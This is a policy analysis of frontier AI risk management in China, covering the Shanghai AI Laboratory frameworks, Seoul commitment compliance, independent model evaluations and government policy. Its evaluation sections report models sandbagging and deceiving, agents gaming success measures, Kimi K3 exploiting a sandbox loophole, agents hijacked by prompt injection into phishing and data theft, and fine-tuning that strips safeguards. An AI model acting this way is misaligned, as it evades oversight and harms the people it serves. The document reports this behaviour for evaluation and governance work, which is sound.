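OpenAI defines the harm more exactly, but no test can show whether a model will contribute to 50 deaths, so the company has to use its judgment, much as a Chinese developer would. The halting conditions are also more alike than their wording suggests, because both allow a developer to release a dangerous model once it believes its safeguards work.

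METR (2025), an American organisation that tests AI models, found that such policies commonly include capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment, security for model weights and safeguards on use. The Shanghai framework has thresholds and halting conditions, so its main weakness is the one in the last row of the table: it is a guideline with no named adopters. Outsiders therefore have nobody to hold to account for following it, whereas they can hold OpenAI to its description of how it will treat its own models.

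### Later versions and the laboratory's own models

The laboratory published version 1.5 of its test report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), in February 2026 and version 2.0 of the framework that July. According to Tse and colleagues, the new framework specifies red lines for cyber offence, biological threats, chemical safety, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control. Loss of control presumably now includes self-replication and scheming, which the 2025 report treated separately.

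It is less clear whether Shanghai AI Laboratory applies the framework to itself. It trains large models, and at WAIC 2025 it presented SafeWork-R1, a reasoning model trained with an emphasis on safety. Yet the 18 models in its 2025 report came from seven other developers: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The laboratory has not publicly promised to hold back any of its own models that crosses a red line. Its models are probably less dangerous than the ones it tested, so this may not matter much yet. But the laboratory could easily state the zone of each model it releases, which would show other Chinese developers what adopting the framework involves.

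### When the weights are public

Most yellow-zone safeguards depend on the developer controlling access to the model. A company that hosts a model can check users' identities, filter answers, close accounts and withdraw the model, but once it publishes the weights, it can't do any of this for copies that other people run.

Tse and colleagues published their companion framework for open-weight models in November 2026. They keep the red and yellow lines of version 2.0 but argue that an open-weight model should cross them at a lower level of capability. In their view, the developer should judge the model by what a skilled and well-funded group could get out of the weights through further training, not by how it behaves at release. The difficulty of this work offers little protection, because a professional team can strip out the safeguards once and upload the result for ordinary users to download.

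The technical evidence supports this caution. Researchers have undone safety training with a small number of harmful examples, which an attacker can prompt the model to write. Methods that make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge tend to hide it rather than remove it, and further training on as few as ten unrelated examples has brought it back. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can also accidentally weaken a model's safeguards.

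According to Tse and colleagues, one of the most durable defences is to keep hazardous material out of the training data, as Moonshot did with hacking material for Kimi K3.1 Pro. But a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt or through a search tool, and researchers cannot yet reliably tell which training texts produce which abilities.

The zones therefore work differently for open-weight models. A developer may publish the weights of a green-zone model only if the risk stays broadly acceptable after others have modified it. In the yellow zone, it should release the model in stages, give access to vetted researchers, or host the model itself while it decides whether to publish the weights. In the red zone, it suspends or postpones release. If a model is found to belong in the red zone only after its weights are public, the developer cannot recall it, and hosting platforms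 and others downstream have to respond.

The companion framework gives a much clearer answer for the pathogen example than the companies' pledges do. If a model's risk is tolerable only with filters, releasing the weights would probably make it intolerable, so a developer following the framework would keep them private, perhaps permanently.

Tse and colleagues do not specify how much lower the open-weight thresholds should be. They call for a "holistic judgment" and add a fourth consideration, societal resilience, meaning how well a society can withstand the harm. A model crosses the threshold when the danger it creates exceeds what society can absorb, so the same model could be acceptable in one year and unacceptable in another. That makes sense for hacking, where defenders can use the model to repair their systems. But it is unclear which society's resilience should count. A developer in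 Beijing releases its weights to the whole world, including countries that do not screen orders for synthetic DNA, and could easily assume that every country is as resilient as the best-prepared ones.

Tse and colleagues also recommend measuring marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people can already obtain. If an equally capable model is already cheap and easy to get, another one adds little. This is a sensible way to avoid burdening harmless releases, but it shares the flaw in Moonshot's rule about hacking, because each company can justify its release by pointing to the previous one. They warn that small increases across successive releases can add up to a large one, and ask developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. They do not say who should order a stop if the trend looks bad, and no single company has much reason to do so.

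They leave loss of control out of their analysis of open-weight risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. They may well be right about the evidence, but the omission is hard to defend. Their own argument that nobody can recall a published model applies at least as strongly to a model that turns out to resist human control as to one that helps a hacker. They promise to add the risk if evidence appears, but that could be too late because release is irreversible.

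Tse and colleagues also illustrate the framework with a real example of staged release, GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai held back for two weeks. Z.ai co-wrote the document, so this is partly a company praising its own conduct. They do not say which zone GLM-5.3 was in or what result would have kept the weights private, so readers cannot tell whether the release depended on a threshold or was only delayed.

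### Who has kept the Seoul promise

The three Chinese signatories of the Seoul Commitments missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing a safety framework, and AI Frontiers reported in October 2025 that none of them had fulfilled its commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such policies. The list includes the large American firms and two companies from outside the West, South Korea's Naver and the Emirati company G42, but no Chinese company.

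Very different frameworks can also comply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that the first set of frameworks covers similar risks but uses different tiers and ways of managing those risks. A Chinese company would not have had to copy anyone else's thresholds.

Zhipu now comes closest to meeting the Seoul commitments. Three of its staff are named as contributors to the open-weight framework, which appeared under the company's international name, Z.ai, 21 months after the deadline. The framework covers much of what companies agreed to in Seoul, including thresholds, tests, safeguards and a halt to release, so on a generous reading Zhipu has kept its promise, though late.

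I think the stricter reading is better. The document makes recommendations to developers in general and states that it "does not offer definitive answers". It doesn't commit Z.ai to applying the red lines to the next GLM model, name anyone at the company who would decide, or give a test result that would stop a release. Seoul signatories promised to set out thresholds and procedures for their own models. Z.ai has helped to write a good description of what such a policy should contain, and could turn it into a policy by adding a few pages of specifics.

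Neither MiniMax nor 01.AI had published a frontier-risk framework as of November 2025, the date of the latest finding. 01.AI's best defence might be that it no longer competes at the frontier, but it could say so in a paragraph. MiniMax would find that argument harder to make.

None of the companies that did not sign the Seoul commitments is known to have published a full framework. Moonshot's statement contains one rule, which covers only hacking, and DeepSeek and Alibaba had no published framework when the Future of Life Institute graded them in 2026.

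Research institutes have done more than companies to write these frameworks. Besides the Shanghai framework, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing, is described in its subtitle as a framework for evaluating and governing frontier risk. CAICT's January 2026 report proposes a framework for industry practice, and TC260's nonbinding guidance covers some of the same dangers. The institutes can write thresholds freely because they have little to lose when a model crosses one, while the companies that would have to cancel a release have mostly left the writing to others.

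## What independent tests of Chinese models found

Outside organizations have supplied most of the public evidence on how dangerous Chinese models are, because Chinese developers publish so little about their own safety tests. These organizations include Shanghai AI Laboratory, Concordia AI and CAICT in China, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Britain's AI Security Institute. They are independent in that none of them built the models it tested, though each has its own interests.

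### Shanghai AI Laboratory's first round

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab published test results for 18 models, eight of them Chinese (DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and six Alibaba models). None crossed a red line, but the results varied widely by type of risk.

| Risk area | Zone of the 18 models, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | All green |
| Uncontrolled AI research | All green |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
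| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow not ruled out for most |
| Collusion between agents | No zone, because the risk depends on more than a model's capabilities |

In the persuasion test, a model tries to change the opinion of a person or another model through conversation, and succeeds if the opinion shifts enough. This test gave the clearest yellow result, but the result is hard to interpret because a good human debater would presumably succeed too. The worry is more about scale, since one model can hold a huge number of these conversations at once.

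The deception tests checked whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure and whether they deliberately underperform to hide their abilities. The yellow results for deception and self-replication came from reasoning models. The sample included Chinese reasoning models, such as R1, and American ones, such as OpenAI's o4-mini. The laboratory's summary distinguished reasoning models from the rest, but not Chinese models from foreign ones.

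In the hacking test, the model had a computer with security tools and an internet connection, and had to break into a target and retrieve a hidden string of text. Every model passed, but the laboratory noted that newer ones were gradually scoring worse on safety in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion.

The main limitation is that the laboratory tested models roughly as their developers had released them. It ran most of the open-weight models on its own machines but accessed DeepSeek's models through an online service. By the stricter standard of Tse and colleagues, which takes into account further training by a skilled group, a green result for an open-weight model is incomplete.

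The laboratory also measured general ability, and these scores help explain later results. R1 scored 97.6 percent on competition-style mathematics problems, ahead of o4-mini's 92.6. It trailed o4-mini by 50.3 to 61.2 on tasks that require an assistant to browse the web, handle files and take several steps, and by 47.9 to 62.9 on olympiad programming problems. So in mid-2025 DeepSeek's best model could match a strong American one at answering questions but was clearly behind at completing longer tasks, the ability that hacking and self-replication mostly depend on.

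### The 2026 edition

Liu and colleagues updated the tests in February 2026 with 13 models that had not been in the first round. Eight were again Chinese, this time from Moonshot, ByteDance, MiniMax, Zhipu, Tencent and Alibaba. The five foreign models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The update did not include DeepSeek, although other developers widely build on its models.

The update covers five of the seven risk areas. It omits collusion and, more importantly, biological and chemical risks, the area where the laboratory had been least able to rule out danger.

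Its main findings in the other areas were:

- **Cyber offence.** Models solved easy and medium exercises quickly but consistently failed those that needed long planning. They tended to succeed at the first attempt or not at all, because they were poor at recovering from errors. The laboratory also added 17 more complex scenarios to PACEbench.
- **Persuasion.** Recent reasoning models were much more persuasive than the previous generation. A training method designed to make models harder to manipulate reduced the shifts in their opinions by up to 62 percent.
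- **Deception.** When flawed examples made up just 1 to 5 percent of the training data, a model could become dishonest in areas unrelated to those examples.
- **Uncontrolled AI research.** Agents that build up their own memory and tools can pick up unsafe shortcuts, such as gaming the measure of success. Reminding them to be safe gave only superficial protection.

The deception result matters most for open-weight models. Many companies fine-tune these models on their own data, and few could be sure that 99 percent of it is clean. A user could therefore make a model dishonest by accident, and the original developer would never find out.

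The laboratory's hacking results quickly became outdated. The evaluation ended on 31 January 2026, and by August Z.ai considered GLM-5.3 too good at hacking to release its weights immediately.

The level of risk is also harder to judge from the second report. The overview table in the 2025 report gave a zone for nearly every experiment, but the matching 2026 table describes the experiments without zones. On its project page, AI45Lab, the laboratory's safety research group, presents the new edition as an incremental update and recommends retesting models periodically. Repeated tests are most useful if readers can see when a model moves from green to yellow, which is already difficult because the models tested changed between the two editions.

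### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in late 2025 to track models over time. It describes the platform in *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* as the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. The first release covered models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, in four areas: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

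The platform gives each model a capability score and a safety score. The capability score reflects the model's knowledge and skills, for example in hacking exercises or finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The safety score reflects how well it refuses harmful requests, resists attempts to get round its safeguards, and tells the truth. Concordia AI then publishes a Risk Index for each area. A highly capable model can have a low index if its safeguards are good, which seems to be why the GPT and Claude families had consistently low risk in all four areas.

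Over the year to the third quarter of 2025, the highest index reached by any model rose by 31 percent for cyber offence, 38 percent for biological risks, 17 percent for chemical risks and 50 percent for loss of control. This measure is a running maximum, so it can never fall. The increases show that at least one developer released a riskier model than any before it, but they do not measure the risk of the typical model.

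Trends differed by developer. For DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax, cyber, biological and chemical risk spiked early and then declined. Biological risk rose steeply for Tencent's Hunyuan. Grok, a model family from the American company xAI, had the sharpest rise in loss-of-control risk. If the declines are real, some Chinese developers had been improving their safeguards faster than their models' dangerous abilities grew.

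Safeguards were generally poor across the field:

| Test | Models that did well | Models that did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful biological requests (SOSBench-Bio) | 15% refused more than 80% | 35% refused fewer than 20% |
| Refusing harmful chemical requests (SOSBench-Chem) | 30% refused more than 80% | 25% refused fewer than 40% |
| Resisting attempts to get round safeguards (StrongReject) | 40% scored above 80 | 20% scored below 60 |
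| Honesty (MASK) | Four models scored above 80 | 30% scored below 50 |

Only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 for resisting such attempts. Reasoning models were far more capable than other models but about equally safe, so most of the models with the worst combinations of high capability and low safety were reasoning models. This broadly matches the Shanghai laboratory's results.

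The biological results are the most worrying. Four models did better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory protocols, and two did better than the experts on DNA cloning scenarios. The best performers that Concordia AI named were American (o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5), but a single model with both high capability and weak refusal is enough to cause trouble.

The top-scoring model may have been close to the Shanghai laboratory's cyber threshold. The top score on CyBench, which both organisations use, rose from 25 to 40 in a year, and the laboratory's yellow line on that benchmark is a safety score of 0.6. If the safety score is the share of exercises a model fails, a model that solves 40 percent is exactly on the line. This is only suggestive, because the two organisations may have run the exercises differently.

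Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform at WAIC on 19 July 2026. On 12 August, it announced in a headline that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that multiple models had crossed a "key threshold". The headline does not identify the models or the threshold, so it is not evidence against Chinese developers in particular. GLM-5.3 is probably not one of the models, since it came out two days after the headline.

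A severalfold rise is much larger than the 17 to 50 percent of the first release. Some of it may come from the new version, if Concordia AI changed the tests or how it combines them, but some is probably real. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. If misuse safeguards kept improving, the later jump came mainly from more capable models or from loss-of-control risks.

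The index's safety score describes models as released, so it overstates the safety of open-weight models, whose refusals an attacker can remove. This weakness matters especially for China. Concordia AI found that open-weight and proprietary models had similar capability and safety overall, but similar scores imply a higher real risk for the open-weight ones.

### CAICT's tests of coding models

CAICT's tests provide the most detailed Chinese evidence on misuse. In November 2025, it published full results for the 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, after releasing partial results that July. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, summarised the full results. CAICT rated one model as controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium risk and two as high risk, and the group as a whole as medium risk.

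In the first set of tests, users asked for code in ordinary language. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could have done real harm without changes. When testers used more advanced ways to bypass the safeguards, models refused less than 40 percent of the time. In the second set, testers asked models to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes, and the models resisted 53.7 percent of the time. CAICT also tested how well models describe code in words and found errors but less potential for misuse.

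CAICT warned that such models could make autonomous cyberattacks possible on a wide scale. At about the same time, researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences concluded that current models did not yet pose a significant threat in real-world attacks. They used PACEbench to test seven frontier models, which could exploit some simple flaws but did much worse in networks with several machines. None got past real defences such as web application firewalls.

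The two conclusions are compatible, because a model that cannot break into a defended network by itself may still give an amateur attack code that the amateur could not have written. CAICT mostly measured the risk of models helping amateurs, which arises earlier and depends more on a model's safeguards than on its skill. The PACEbench results do not show that a small business with no firewall is safe.

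CAICT did not report any tests on biological or chemical weapons. Concordia AI found this surprising, because CAICT's president had publicly stressed those dangers. In February 2026, CAICT released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark, which added a "frontier safety" category covering deception, loss of control, model self-awareness, and misuse in dangerous fields. This was a change of direction, because CAICT's published results had narrowed in 2025, covering only hallucinations and coding models, according to a later issue of *AI Safety in China*.

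The results have lagged behind the plan, and the categories that CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark. CAICT's first results of 2026 covered AI agents that run on users' own devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse to carry out unsafe or malicious tasks, as one would expect from companies that have spent years preparing for content tests.

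### The American evaluation of DeepSeek

In the autumn of 2025 CAISI, the US Commerce Department's renamed AI safety institute, evaluated three DeepSeek models: R1, R1-0528 (an updated version that the Shanghai laboratory had also tested) and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* concluded that DeepSeek lagged behind in performance, cost, security and adoption.

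BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that DeepSeek's R1-0528 was 12 times more likely than the American models to be hijacked by malicious instructions while working as an agent. In the simulations, hijacked agents took part in phishing, ran malware and stole data. When testers tried to get round the models' safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

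The 94 percent is much higher than anything CAICT reported, but CAISI counted how often the model went along with a malicious request, while CAICT counted how often a non-expert ended up with code that worked. A model could comply with most malicious requests and still rarely produce working code for a non-expert. The "12 times" figure is a ratio, so it does not show how often hijacking happened. The same ratio could describe 1 percent versus 12 percent, which would be bad, or 8 percent versus 96 percent, which would make the model unusable as an agent.

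The difference between open and closed models does not fully explain CAISI's results, because gpt-oss also has open weights. DeepSeek could presumably have trained its models to refuse more and still released them openly.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did, and that one American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best at a cost 35 percent lower on average. These findings are useful to someone choosing a chatbot, but they have little bearing on catastrophic risk.

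Its adoption figures are more relevant. They show that use of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025. The starting point was low, since R1 only made the company famous that month, but wider use means that weaknesses in the models can affect more people.

### Britain's tests and the size of the lag

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute examined DeepSeek's safeguards against misuse for hacking. It found that a user could get past them with almost no effort or skill, according to *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. The American evaluation had found much the same weakness in DeepSeek's models nine months earlier.

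ASPI also cited estimates that a Chinese laboratory could be as little as four months away from a model like Anthropic's Mythos, which Anthropic considered too powerful for general release. Four months is the low end of those estimates, and a model that matched Mythos overall might not match it at hacking.

Even so, a lag of a few months matters a great deal when the follower publishes its weights. An American company can restrict its most dangerous model to vetted customers, but that protects the rest of the world only until another developer releases an equivalent. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese developers defend openness partly on the grounds that security teams can inspect and adapt open models. That is a fair argument, but it works best when defenders get the model first, as Z.ai attempted with GLM-5.3.

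Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the risks that American companies were debating. His doubt may be justified for the risk of models resisting human control. But the tests show that safeguards against misuse were already weak, and given the lag, Chinese models were months away from the capability that would make that weakness dangerous.

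The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that the American company Frontier Security found Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploiting a loophole in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a model from other systems, during cybersecurity testing. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Alex Colville of ASPI reviewed Chinese laboratories' technical papers. They described agents using network access that their sandboxes already allowed, and sometimes crashing internal infrastructure, but none disclosed an escape from a properly secured sandbox. A sandbox with a loophole is arguably not properly secured, so the two accounts are compatible. Notably, though, the more serious case was found by an outside company.

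### Agreement, disagreement and the testers' interests

Chinese and Western testers agree most about safeguards. CAISI and the British institute found DeepSeek's safeguards easy to bypass, CAICT found that most of the Chinese coding models it tested could be used for attacks, and only two American model families consistently held up in Concordia AI's tests. This is the best-supported finding about Chinese models, because two of the four testers are Chinese and had no obvious reason to exaggerate it. CAISI's ranking of abilities also fits the Shanghai laboratory's figures. According to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*, DeepSeek trailed the American models most in software engineering and cybersecurity. The laboratory had already found R1 weaker at this kind of long, practical work.

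They even share some equipment. The Shanghai laboratory ran its tests of agents on Inspect, open-source software from the British institute.

Testers disagree mostly about what to test. CAICT observed that foreign evaluations concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, and Chinese ones on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. The Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI are exceptions, since both look for the same dangers as Western testers. The testers conflict directly over politics. CAISI counted it as a fault when a model repeated the party's account of events, whereas a Chinese regulator could fail a model for contradicting that account.

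CAISI's interests are the easiest to see. Its evaluation came out of President Trump's AI Action Plan, which calls for federal testing of foreign AI and aims to secure American leadership in AI. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the US commerce secretary used the results to warn that relying on such models is "dangerous and shortsighted". These interests probably affected CAISI's choice of questions more than the answers. An agency interested only in safety would have had little reason to compare prices or to leave out other countries' models. The finding about safeguards holds up despite these interests because Chinese testers found something similar.

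CAICT has reasons to be lenient, since it runs the companies' voluntary commitments and belongs to a ministry that promotes the industry. But it also offers testing to companies, and finding problems creates demand for more tests. Its habit of anonymising results suggests that the incentive to be lenient is stronger, since anonymity lets it report that two models are high-risk without embarrassing anyone.

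Concordia AI wants people to take frontier risk seriously, so a headline about risks rising severalfold suits its mission. It also partnered with Z.ai, the kind of company it monitors, to write the open-weight framework. Neither its mission nor this partnership would lead it to rank OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as the safest, so that result deserves some trust.

Shanghai AI Laboratory judged models against thresholds it had set itself, and because it also develops models, strict thresholds would hurt it if regulators adopted them. But it placed most models in the yellow zone for persuasion and declined to say they were safe on biology, a result it could easily have misrepresented. The British institute has less reason to protect a domestic developer, but it relies on American developers for early access to their models. A Chinese company that has not given it early access has less chance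 to fix a weakness before anyone reports it.

The best check on these interests would be for two testers to run the same test on the same model and publish both results. In March 2026 the Shanghai laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, became chair of a new AI safety working group at TC260, and at its first meeting he suggested that countries could recognise each other's evaluation results. This looks feasible for hacking and biology tests, because the testers already use some of the same tools. Recognising a whole Chinese safety certificate would be much harder, because it also covers political content.

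## Frontier risk in Chinese government policy at home and abroad

The Chinese government could resolve much of what voluntary pledges and outside tests leave uncertain. Officials already inspect chatbots before their public release and could extend those inspections to cover biological weapons or loss of control. So far they have addressed these risks mainly through guidance and speeches, while the binding rules focus on content.

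### What a developer must do before release

The main binding rules are still the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023. They cover anyone who offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, regardless of how capable the model is. They don't cover companies that train a model and use it only in-house, or that serve only customers abroad.

A company that wants to launch a chatbot goes through roughly these steps:

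1. It vets its training data. TC260's technical document of February 2024, the forerunner of the national standard, requires a sample check of each source. The company must drop a source if more than 5 percent of the material is illegal or harmful.
2. It compiles a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and runs the national standard's content tests.
3. It sends an assessment report to the provincial office of the cyberspace regulator, with the keyword list, the test questions and the user agreement. Officials try out the model themselves before the national office decides.
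4. Once the regulator has registered the service, the company may launch it.

If the pathogen model from the earlier example went through this procedure, officials might never ask it about pathogens, which are not among the standard's 31 risks. A careful company could include such questions in its bank under terrorism, but it is not required to.

Publishing the model's weights may not trigger the procedure, because the Interim Measures regulate services, and a developer that posts them on a foreign website is arguably not offering a service in China.

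Still, the procedure gives Beijing compulsory access to models before launch, which London and Washington lack. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the American equivalent, a June 2026 executive order that encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of early access for classified tests of advanced hacking abilities. American officials therefore need a company's consent to test for a dangerous capability, while Chinese officials mostly use their compulsory access to check content.

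### Other binding rules

A 2023 regulation on ethics review comes somewhat closer to covering dangerous research. The science ministry and nine other departments require institutions to send certain projects to outside experts for a second review. These include highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings where safety or health is at stake, so a company building an AI agent to run a chemical plant might have to submit its plans. However, the experts review the project's ethics, and the regulation does not require testing what the finished system can do.

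In October 2025, the national legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law to address AI for the first time, with effect from January 2026. The new article commits the state to support research on algorithms, build up training data and computing power, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. The amendment also raised fines for breaches of existing cybersecurity duties, but it gave AI developers no new duties. The new article mainly gives regulators a statute to cite if they later want to require risk assessments.

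The export controls on some AI hacking tools that the government proposed in October 2026 are a partial exception because they target a dangerous capability directly, which is unusual in Chinese AI regulation. But they would probably leave open-weight releases largely unaffected. The title of Concordia AI's briefing on them includes the phrase "not the end of open weight".

### Party decisions and the Politburo

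Ministries turn the direction set by Party documents into rules, so both the content of these documents and the section in which each item appears matter. The Central Committee's July 2024 decision, a programme of reforms due for completion by 2029, presents AI in its passages on industry as a strategic sector to promote. The section on culture calls for better ways to develop and manage generative AI, alongside the management of online content. The call for an AI safety supervision system appears in the section on public safety, next to cybersecurity and close to biosecurity and the safety of food and medicine.

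This placement suggests the leadership saw AI safety as more than content control, which had its own passage. But the decision doesn't define the supervision system or name a ministry to build it. A stricter version of the existing chatbot registration would arguably satisfy the decision.

Xi went further in April 2025, at a study session of the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials who lead the party. According to the official account, he said AI brings unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks and challenges. He called for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning of risks and respond to emergencies. He did not list the risks, and much of the session was about self-reliance in chips and software and using AI across the economy.

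Emergency response is better suited to catastrophic risk than to content control, because offensive chatbot output does not require an emergency plan. The national emergency plan that the government revised in February 2025 already included AI safety among the matters authorities should monitor.

The leadership also wants AI adopted quickly and widely. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 targets more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. The risks it lists are opaque models, hallucinations (confident but false answers) and algorithmic discrimination. Officials who have to meet the 2027 target have little reason to delay an agent's launch over a risk the plan doesn't mention.

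### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260's nonbinding AI Safety Governance Framework contains the most specific official writing on catastrophic risk. The first version, from September 2024, warned that AI could greatly reduce the expertise that non-specialists need to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also described loss of control in terms similar to those in Western safety papers. TC260 said it could not rule out that future systems would acquire outside resources by themselves, copy themselves, become self-aware and try to take power from humans.

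Version 2.0, published a year later, made preventing loss of control one of the framework's guiding principles. It also outlined a way to grade risks by a system's setting of use, level of intelligence and scale of use. Together with the circuit breakers and the advice on training data, this gives developers a fair idea of which risks concern TC260, but the framework doesn't explain how to test a model for them. The Shanghai framework is meant to fill that gap.

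Version 3.0 followed in September 2026, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. Concordia AI presented it as a clue to China's position in the coming talks. Two weeks earlier, a headline in Concordia AI's newsletter had reported that China's AI regulator was flagging risks from loss of control and from AI in biology. The regulator's warning is probably the more important change, because the regulator can impose requirements, while a standards committee can only propose them.

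Guidance can take effect through standards. TC260 turns a framework into a list of planned standards and drafts them one by one, and the regulator applies them when it reviews companies. The content tests became unavoidable through this process. According to AI Safety in China, TC260 published its first list in January 2025 to carry out the 2024 framework, but had not updated it for version 2.0 of the framework by April 2026.

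The new AI safety working group under Zhou Bowen will probably write the next list. Its vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the police ministry and a state centre that evaluates the security of IT products. So the group does include people from bodies with influence over companies, which CnAISDA lacks. At its first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". The priorities that TC260 announced days later were more ordinary:

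- classifying and grading the security of AI applications
- assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is
- services in which AI imitates a human companion
- agent safety
- guardrails, meaning controls that keep a model within set limits
- data security and personal information

Work on agents and guardrails could cover loss of control, and guardrails could cover weapons, but the list does not single out either danger.

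A state-affiliated study also supports this order of priorities, ranking loss of control as a medium-to-low priority. Zhang Yaqin, a Tsinghua professor prominent in Chinese AI policy debates, said in a lecture in December 2025 that truly autonomous general intelligence was 15 to 20 years away. In the same lecture he raised his rating of the threat of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse from "low" to "medium". On his timetable, a regulator could reasonably deal with weapons first and loss of control later. If that timetable is too long, the standards may still be unwritten when developers need them.

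### The 2026 guidance on AI agents

In early 2026 an agent called OpenClaw spread rapidly in China, and the official response shows how quickly the state can act when a danger is familiar. On 5 February, the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that some versions carried fairly high security risks. In mid-March, the national cybersecurity emergency team warned of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions on a web page trick the agent into leaking data. It also warned of malicious plugins and of the agent misreading instructions. A week later, the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, issued a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which warned that the agent could spread misinformation. The manual received more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu.

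TC260 then released a draft practice guide on installing, configuring, using and removing OpenClaw and choosing a cloud service to run it on. All of this happened within about two months, according to AI Safety in China. AIIA's pledge on agent safety, which 13 companies signed in early February, came slightly earlier.

The official warnings treat agents mainly as insecure software. They focus on outsiders hijacking an agent and barely address agents that pursue goals their operators never gave them. An agent with few permissions does less damage whether a hacker or its own faulty reasoning is directing it, so the guidance may slightly reduce loss-of-control risk, even though its drafters were worried about data theft.

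### What China proposes abroad

On 26 July 2025, at WAIC, the government published its 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan. Most of the points concern infrastructure, data, energy, open-source software, industrial uses and help for developing countries. The point on safety calls for timely risk assessment, tiered management, an AI testing system and sharing information about threats. It sets no thresholds and leaves each government to decide which risks to assess.

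The same day, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its provisional base, and Xi promoted the idea at that autumn's Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea. Chinese officials presented it chiefly as a way to share the benefits of AI and narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and secondarily as a way to coordinate governance. The offer is attractive to governments that have no frontier developers and cannot do much about catastrophic risk themselves. The organization would also make China the host of an institution it had designed, after it was absent from the founding of the international network of safety institutes.

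China's other preferred forum is the United Nations. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved 40 members for a new scientific panel on AI. The two from China are Song Haitao, who runs an AI institute at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba Cloud. AI Safety in China describes both as focused on applications, capacity-building and institutional governance. The United States called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN mandate". China can support the UN as a venue for AI safety with little risk that the UN will soon impose anything, because the United States, which has the strongest developers, rejects the UN's role.

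Xi spoke about AI safety more often in 2026. In July he attended WAIC for the first time and spoke there about the danger of losing control of AI. At the White House on 24 September, he urged safeguards to keep AI "under human control" (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). He used nearly the same words when he met Trump again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

The phrase had already appeared in China's 2021 AI ethics norms and in the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi announced in 2023. A ministry can easily ignore a phrase in an ethics document, but it is harder to ignore when the president repeats it to his American counterpart. None of these statements specified how to keep AI under control, or who would be responsible if a company failed to do so.

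### The talks with the United States

China and the United States held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society says this was mainly because diplomats and White House generalists ran them without institutions that could test models or had power over developers.

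The Trump administration's talks began with a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Beijing announced that the summit had produced an AI dialogue, but Washington issued no matching statement at first. In September, during a round of trade consultations in the United States, the two sides held what the Chinese commerce ministry called their first AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who also lead the trade negotiations, led the dialogue.

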